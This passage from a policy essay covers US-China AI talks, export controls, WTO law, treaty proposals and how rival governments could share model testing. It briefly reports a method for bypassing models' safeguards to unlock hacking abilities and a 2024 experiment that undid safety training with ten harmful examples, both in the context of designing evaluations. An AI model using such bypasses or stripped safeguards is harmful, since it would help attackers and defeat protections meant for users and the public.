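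Xi's state visit to Washington in September produced a little more detail. Xinhua, the Chinese state news agency, listed the outcomes in *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026). They include an AI Dialogue on risks and benefits, with the next exchange in November, and a channel for communicating about AI incidents. The two militaries also agreed to conclude a memorandum on crisis communication. The Institute for Security and Technology, an American non-profit, noted that the summit ended without a formal AI agreement (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, *Before the first AI crisis*, 2026).

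The incident channel is the most concrete result, but its terms are vague. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reported that it was unclear which incidents would be serious enough to justify using it. In mid-November, the governments still had not said publicly who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November* (2026).

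Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on November 19. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). The Chinese account, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), reports more generally that Xi called for more coordination on AI safety risks and for AI to remain under human control. It does not mention a military agreement.

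Before the Shenzhen meeting, Bessent said he expected the two sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release, according to *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). This is the most useful part of the agenda for trade, because a shared testing method would make it much easier for either government to restrict a dangerous model without singling out the other's companies.

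### Testing institutes and UN bodies

Most practical cooperation on testing takes place without China. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes, launched in November 2024, links government bodies that evaluate models. Its founding members are Australia, Canada, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom, the United States and the EU. The members have run joint tests in several languages, and in December 2025 they replaced the word "safety" in the network's name with "measurement, evaluation and science". In February 2025 China created a counterpart to the institutes, the China AI Safety and Development Association.

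The United Nations includes both blocs but does not test AI models. In August 2025 the General Assembly created a scientific panel of 40 experts to assess AI research, and a Global Dialogue on AI Governance, where governments discuss policy. Neither body can make binding rules. When the Assembly appointed the panel's members in February 2026, the United States was one of two countries that voted against the appointments.

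China has also been building its own partnerships. In July 2025 it proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization with headquarters in Shanghai. A year later, at a conference there, it formed AI partnerships with 28 countries, mainly in the Global South, according to Asia Times (2026).

### Do security restrictions damage cooperation?

One argument holds that calling every restriction a security measure makes safety cooperation harder:

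1. Governments cite security for restrictions on AI that also have commercial aims.
2. A rival therefore cannot tell a genuine warning about a model from an attempt to win customers for a domestic company.
3. Safety cooperation depends on each side believing the other's tests and warnings.
4. Each new restriction therefore makes cooperation less likely.

Its premise about mixed motives is sound, as CAISI's commercial tasks show, but its premise that a rival can't tell the difference is too strong. Anyone can download GLM-5.2, so a Chinese laboratory that knew CAISI's exact method could repeat its tests of the model. A rival has to rely more on trust when a claim is about a model it can't examine.

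The opposing argument is that restrictions and cooperation can coexist:

1. Some foreign AI poses a real threat, and a government that did nothing would leave its people exposed.
2. Restrictions give a government something to offer in exchange for safety commitments.
3. Rivals cooperate on dangers they share even when they distrust each other's motives, as the United States and the Soviet Union did on nuclear weapons.
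4. Technical cooperation can therefore continue while the restrictions stay.

The comparison with nuclear weapons is imperfect because Washington and Moscow did not sell each other reactors or compete for the same civilian customers, so neither had much reason to suspect that a warning about fallout was a sales tactic. Three events in 2026 better illustrate how the arguments apply to AI.

### The June export order against Anthropic

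On June 12, 2026, the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to obtain a licence before giving any foreign person access to its Mythos and Fable models. The order covered people in every country and Anthropic's own foreign employees in the United States. According to the law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), another American company had reportedly told officials about a way to bypass the models' safeguards and use their full hacking abilities. Anthropic could not quickly separate foreign users from American ones, so it switched the models off for everyone.

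Two weeks later, the department exempted certain trusted partners from the licence requirement for Mythos 5, along with the foreign employees of those partners and of Anthropic. The exemption didn't cover Fable 5, but Anthropic was releasing Fable models to the public again by November, when the research group Epoch AI reported on Fable 5.2.

Mayer Brown found some factual basis for the Commerce Department's fear that foreign military intelligence services could use the models, given their reported abilities. But the firm found no precedent for requiring licences for every foreigner in the world because of a danger tied to countries such as China and Russia. Commerce had also advised companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote access to software on a cloud server was not an export. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued, arguing among other things that the order exceeded the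 government's legal powers.

The order cut an American company off from its foreign customers, so it was not protectionist in the usual sense. It still damaged trust, because businesses and government users in allied countries lost access without warning or any contractual remedy (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026, *Sovereign by necessity?*). *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, a commentary from the British defence think tank RUSI, predicts that such decisions will push other countries towards their own models and towards Chinese open-weight ones. Singapore's national AI programme already builds on Alibaba's Qwen. If other countries make this shift, the United States will have less influence over how safely they use AI.

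WTO rules constrain an order like this much less than they constrain a ban on foreign models. The GATT's ban on export restrictions, which China cites against the American chip controls, covers only goods. The GATS mainly protects foreign suppliers, not foreign customers. Canada would therefore have little basis for a complaint if a Canadian hospital lost access to Claude. It would have a slightly better case if a Canadian company sold a product built on Claude, because the order would affect the company's own ability to supply a service.

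### Distillation and China's draft controls

On September 8, 2026, three US security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and Alibaba, of "industrial-scale" distillation, according to The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* (2026). Distillation means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. OpenAI and Anthropic forbid customers from using it to build competing products, but the technique is common and not illegal in itself.

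This episode supports the argument that security claims breed distrust. The agencies presented a largely commercial dispute, about who may copy whose work, as a security matter. A US official told Reuters for *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* (2026) that Washington saw distillation as the main reason Chinese models had narrowed the gap with American ones. Chinese officials had reportedly defended the practice as a standard technique during talks in July. Distillation also raises a safety concern, because a company can copy a model's abilities without copying its safeguards. But a government worried mainly about that would test the resulting models, whoever made them.

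China published draft export controls on 23 AI technologies on October 16. They would restrict the deployment of certain models overseas, but not access through websites, apps or APIs, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026). Technology that companies have already published in open-source releases or papers is exempt. The commerce ministry said one aim was to prevent misuse, and that most AI technology would remain freely exportable. Until the final list takes effect, exporters must register the listed technologies in advance, according to ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026).

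The Chinese draft would restrict cooperation on testing less than the American order. Under the draft, an American evaluator could still download a published Chinese model or send it questions through an API. Under the reasoning of the June order, a Chinese evaluator who did the same with a controlled American model would be receiving an export, and the company would need a licence.

### What has survived the restrictions

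Accusations and restrictions have not so far stopped the US and Chinese governments from talking about dangers they share. Xi's state visit began 15 days after the distillation accusations. The Shenzhen meeting took place three days after the Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced chips, including chips in overseas data centres where Chinese companies rent computing power. Bessent said the understanding on military AI had "nothing to do with competition", according to AsiaOne.

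The claim that restrictions create leverage has much less support. Xinhua lists no outcome in which one side relaxed an AI restriction in return for a safety commitment. The chips may also be losing their value as a bargaining tool. Bessent said Chinese companies had ordered few of Nvidia's H200 chips, the most advanced they can buy under licence, because China was building up its own supply.

Cooperation is weakest where one side would have to rely on the other's evidence. An incident channel or a promise about human control can work without either government accepting the other's test results. Cooperation on model evaluations is harder without that acceptance, and the two sides have so far announced only an intention to exchange practices. Distrust caused by restrictions probably explains part of this, but not all. The Geneva talks of 2024 came before most of the measures against DeepSeek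 and other Chinese AI companies, and they also produced no joint testing.

The motives for safety talks are also mixed. Former American officials argue that the talks give Washington insight into Chinese advances and vulnerabilities (Chow 2026, *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*). This gives the United States a good reason to attend, but it also gives China a good reason to disclose little.

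### Proposals for an AI safety treaty

Some researchers want to use trade itself to enforce safety standards. Robert Trager and colleagues proposed in *International Governance of Civilian AI* (2023) that governments create an International AI Organization, modelled partly on the UN agency that audits how countries oversee civil aviation. It would certify jurisdictions, not companies or individual models:

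1. The organisation sets minimum standards for how a country oversees AI development.
2. Each country licenses and supervises its own developers.
3. The organisation checks whether the country's oversight meets the standards, and certifies the country if it does.
4. Certified countries refuse imports of goods whose supply chains involve AI from uncertified countries.
5. They can also refuse to export specialised AI hardware to uncertified countries.

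This design spares the organisation from inspecting every company and gives governments a commercial reason to join. It could also restrict far more than chatbots. If a factory in an uncertified country used AI to design a chair, the ban could apply to the chair.

Newer proposals focus on which models need oversight. Most set a threshold for the computation used to train a model, measured in floating-point operations, or single arithmetic steps. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) found that the proposed thresholds ranged from 10²¹ to 10²⁵ operations, a ten-thousandfold difference. Trager and colleagues suggested 10²⁴. The EU's AI Act uses 10²⁵ to identify general-purpose models that may pose systemic risks.

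Scholefield and colleagues recommend a treaty that, above the threshold, requires audits of a developer's models, information security and management. An international network of AI safety institutes would oversee the audits and could order a pause if the risks were unacceptable. Other proposals go further. One by Tolga Bilge would move development above 10²³ operations into a joint international laboratory and ban it above 2.5 × 10²⁵, a level that most of today's leading models probably exceed.

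A computation threshold is origin-neutral, and these thresholds would bind American companies at least as tightly as Chinese ones, so a treaty of this kind would be easier to defend in trade law than to negotiate. It would also need both the United States and China, which together control about 90 per cent of the computing power used to develop and run the most advanced systems, according to Woodward and Rogoyski.

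### Could a treaty shut out non-members?

A ban on AI from uncertified countries would breach MFN. A treaty does not take away the WTO rights of a country that never signed it, so the members could not solve this by agreeing among themselves and would need an exception.

The closest precedent is a dispute over a United States ban on shrimp from countries it had not certified as protecting sea turtles from drowning in fishing nets. India, Malaysia, Pakistan and Thailand complained. In 1998 the Appellate Body accepted that the ban's aim fell under the general exceptions, but ruled against the ban because of how the United States applied it. The United States had required other countries to adopt essentially the same programme as its own, had negotiated seriously with countries in the Americas but not with the complainants, and had refused shrimp from uncertified countries even when the boats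 used turtle-safe nets.

The United States then changed its guidelines to accept programmes of comparable effectiveness, and offered to negotiate with the Asian countries. Malaysia challenged the ban again and lost in 2001. A government can therefore condition imports on another country's policies if it is flexible about how that country meets the standard.

The shrimp ruling is a serious problem for a scheme that certifies only jurisdictions. If China were uncertified, a Chinese developer whose model passed every test would still be shut out, like a boat with turtle-safe nets from an uncertified country. A lawful scheme would need a way for such a developer to qualify on its own. An AI ban would also face a necessity test, which requires a closer connection between the measure and its aim than the natural resources exception used in the shrimp case. The gambling ruling held that a government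 need not negotiate first, but this concerned only the necessity test. Negotiating with some countries and not others can still count as unjustified discrimination under the opening clause of the exceptions article.

#### The Montreal Protocol

The Montreal Protocol of 1987, which phases out chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, forbids its members to trade in those chemicals with non-members. During the negotiations, a legal expert from the GATT secretariat advised that the general exceptions would probably cover the ban. The protocol also lets members trade with a non-member if a meeting of the parties finds that it complies with the controls. This resembles the flexibility the Appellate Body later required in the shrimp case.

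No government ever challenged the Montreal Protocol's ban on trade in ozone-depleting substances with non-parties, so no trade panel has ruled on it. Every UN member state has since joined the treaty, so none is left outside to complain. An AI treaty could follow the same path only if the main producers joined early. Ozone negotiators also had a simpler task, because customs officers can identify a cylinder of refrigerant but can't see which model a foreign company used to design a product.

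#### The waiver for certified diamonds

In the 1990s rebel groups in Angola and Sierra Leone paid for their wars with diamonds. Since January 2003 members of the Kimberley Process have certified that their rough diamonds do not fund such groups, and have traded them only with one another. Eleven WTO members, including the United States, Japan and Canada, asked for permission to exclude non-participants. In May 2003 the General Council granted a waiver from the most-favoured-nation (MFN) rule and the ban on import and export restrictions, which members have since extended.

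A waiver would protect an AI treaty better than any exception could, because no panel would need to decide whether the ban was necessary. But the WTO's founding agreement requires exceptional circumstances and an end date, and members review any waiver longer than a year annually. Three-quarters of the members can approve a waiver, but in practice they seek consensus, so China or the United States could block one for a treaty that excluded it. The diamond waiver covers only goods, while a treaty on chatbots would need a waiver from the GATS.

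#### Recognition agreements

Article VII of the GATS lets a country recognise licences and certificates granted in some countries and not others. Britain could, for example, accept a Canadian certificate for AI suppliers but not a Brazilian one. But it would have to give Brazil an adequate opportunity to negotiate a similar arrangement, and could not use recognition to discriminate between countries.

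Recognition would not let members of a treaty exclude outsiders. A certified Canadian company would not have to repeat the test in Britain, but a Brazilian company could still enter the British market by passing it there. The article also may not cover safety tests, because it concerns standards for suppliers of services, and a safety test examines a model. A government could reduce this doubt by making the test a condition of the supplier's licence. For AI in goods, the TBT agreement encourages similar arrangements and asks members to accept one another's test results where possible.

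#### The UN Security Council

The security exception lets WTO members carry out their obligations under the UN Charter even when there is no emergency. In July 2000 the Security Council ordered all states to stop importing rough diamonds from Sierra Leone, a WTO member, unless its government had certified them. Governments that obeyed did not need a WTO waiver. When the Council considered the Kimberley Process in 2003, it only expressed strong support, which created no obligation, so participants in the process had reason to ask the WTO for a waiver.

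The United States, China, Russia, Britain and France can each veto a UN Security Council decision, so this route could never exclude a rival bloc's models. It would work against a danger that the rivals all wanted to suppress. In 2004 the Council required every state to adopt controls that keep weapons of mass destruction away from terrorists and other non-state groups. A similar resolution could require governments to stop anyone from supplying models that help people make biological weapons.

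| Route | Could it exclude a non-member's models? | Who could stop it |
|---|---|---|
| Treaty ban defended under the general exceptions | Only if outsiders can qualify by meeting the same standard | A WTO panel |
| WTO waiver | Yes, while it lasts | In practice, any WTO member |
| Recognition under the GATS | No | A WTO panel, if it discriminates |
| Security Council decision | Yes | Any permanent member of the Council |

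If WTO members accepted the American proposal to end review of security claims, a closed group would not need any of these routes. But the countries it excluded could retaliate by making security claims of their own, which would also be exempt from review.

### A test that rivals could accept

A rule that shut nobody out because of nationality would avoid most of these problems. Specialists call a related goal regulatory interoperability. Faveri, Shank and colleagues (2025), in *Aiming for AI Interoperability*, define it as intentional overlap and consistency between rules, such as several countries writing the same standard into their laws, so that companies can trade more easily. For AI safety, a testing rule open to rivals would need at least five features:

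1. Technical criteria, such as training computation or measured hacking ability, decide which models need a test.
2. Governments publish the method and the pass mark in advance, but keep the individual questions secret so that developers cannot train on them.
3. A developer from any country can use any approved laboratory, and laboratories from any country can apply for approval.
4. The laboratory publishes the conditions of each test with the score.
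5. A developer whose model fails can see why, correct the model and try again.

Publishing test conditions matters because someone who sees only the scores could easily draw the wrong conclusion. When the British and American institutes measured Kimi K3's hacking ability, they switched off the American models' safeguards to find the most those models could do, as Woodward and Rogoyski note. CAISI left those safeguards on for its misuse tests of GLM-5.2. Both choices suited what the testers wanted to measure.

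#### Access to weights

Evaluators in any country can download Kimi K3 and examine its weights, but they cannot do this with the leading American models, whose developers keep the weights secret partly to prevent theft. A rule that required access to weights would therefore burden American developers much more than Chinese ones. A rule that accepted API access would be easier for American companies but would make it harder for evaluators to find hidden instructions. One compromise is for foreign evaluators to work under supervision on the company's own machines.

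Even allied governments have not settled what access evaluators should have to AI models. The EU's code of practice asks AI developers to give outside evaluators "appropriate access" without defining the term, according to RUSI, and companies hesitate to give the EU's AI Office access because it is also their regulator.

A pass certificate covers only the version of a model that the laboratory tested, and later changes can remove the model's safeguards. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026) cites a 2024 experiment in which researchers undid a model's safety training with ten harmful examples for less than 20 cents. They did this to both an open-weight model and a closed one that OpenAI let customers retrain. A careful rule would require the laboratory to try to remove the safeguards before scoring any model that customers can modify. That would probably burden Chinese developers more, because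 they release the weights of more of their best models. A government could defend the difference as the United States defended its tuna labels, provided it treated American open models the same way.

#### Secrecy

In June 2026 President Trump signed an executive order that invites American developers to show the government their most advanced models before release. RUSI explains that a classified threshold determines which models the order covers. Secrecy may be sensible for a voluntary national scheme, since rivals could learn from a published threshold what American officials fear most. A secret threshold would not work for a rule that foreign companies had to obey, because neither they nor a WTO panel could check that the rule applied equally. RUSI contrasts the order with the EU's AI Act, which sets out publicly when the AI Office may request information and evaluate a model.

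The results can be as sensitive as the threshold. A full report of how a model broke into a network would be a guide for attackers and would show a rival government what the model could do. Evaluators could share only a score and a short description of the danger, but the other side would then have to take more on trust.

#### Trust in foreign evaluators

Even evaluators who trusted one another might disagree, because the science is immature. Scholefield and colleagues report that small changes to the wording of a test can significantly change a model's results, and that no one can anticipate every way a model could cause harm. Britain's institute has said that evaluations cannot yet certify that a system is safe. Tests are better at ruling out a danger than at proving one. A model that cannot answer questions about making a virus probably won't help anyone make one, but a model that answers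 them well may still not help a novice much in a laboratory. If a Chinese institute and an American one reached different verdicts on the same model, each could honestly believe that the other was protecting its own industry.

Gomes proposes relying less on evaluators' word. Chips could produce a verifiable record of what they were running, and an international body like the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites, could oversee the system. But both sides would have to trust the chips' manufacturer. In July 2025 China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia over suspicions that its H20 chips contained backdoors, and it would be unlikely to accept monitoring hardware from an American company. American officials would probably object to Huawei's hardware too.

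A smaller step would avoid several of these obstacles. An American institute and a Chinese one could run the same test on the same open-weight models, such as Kimi K3 and OpenAI's gpt-oss, and compare results. Both developers have published the weights, so neither would have to reveal a secret. If the scores matched, each side would have some evidence that the other tests honestly. If they differed, the institutes could repeat the tests and look for the cause, which they could not do if only one of them had access to the model.
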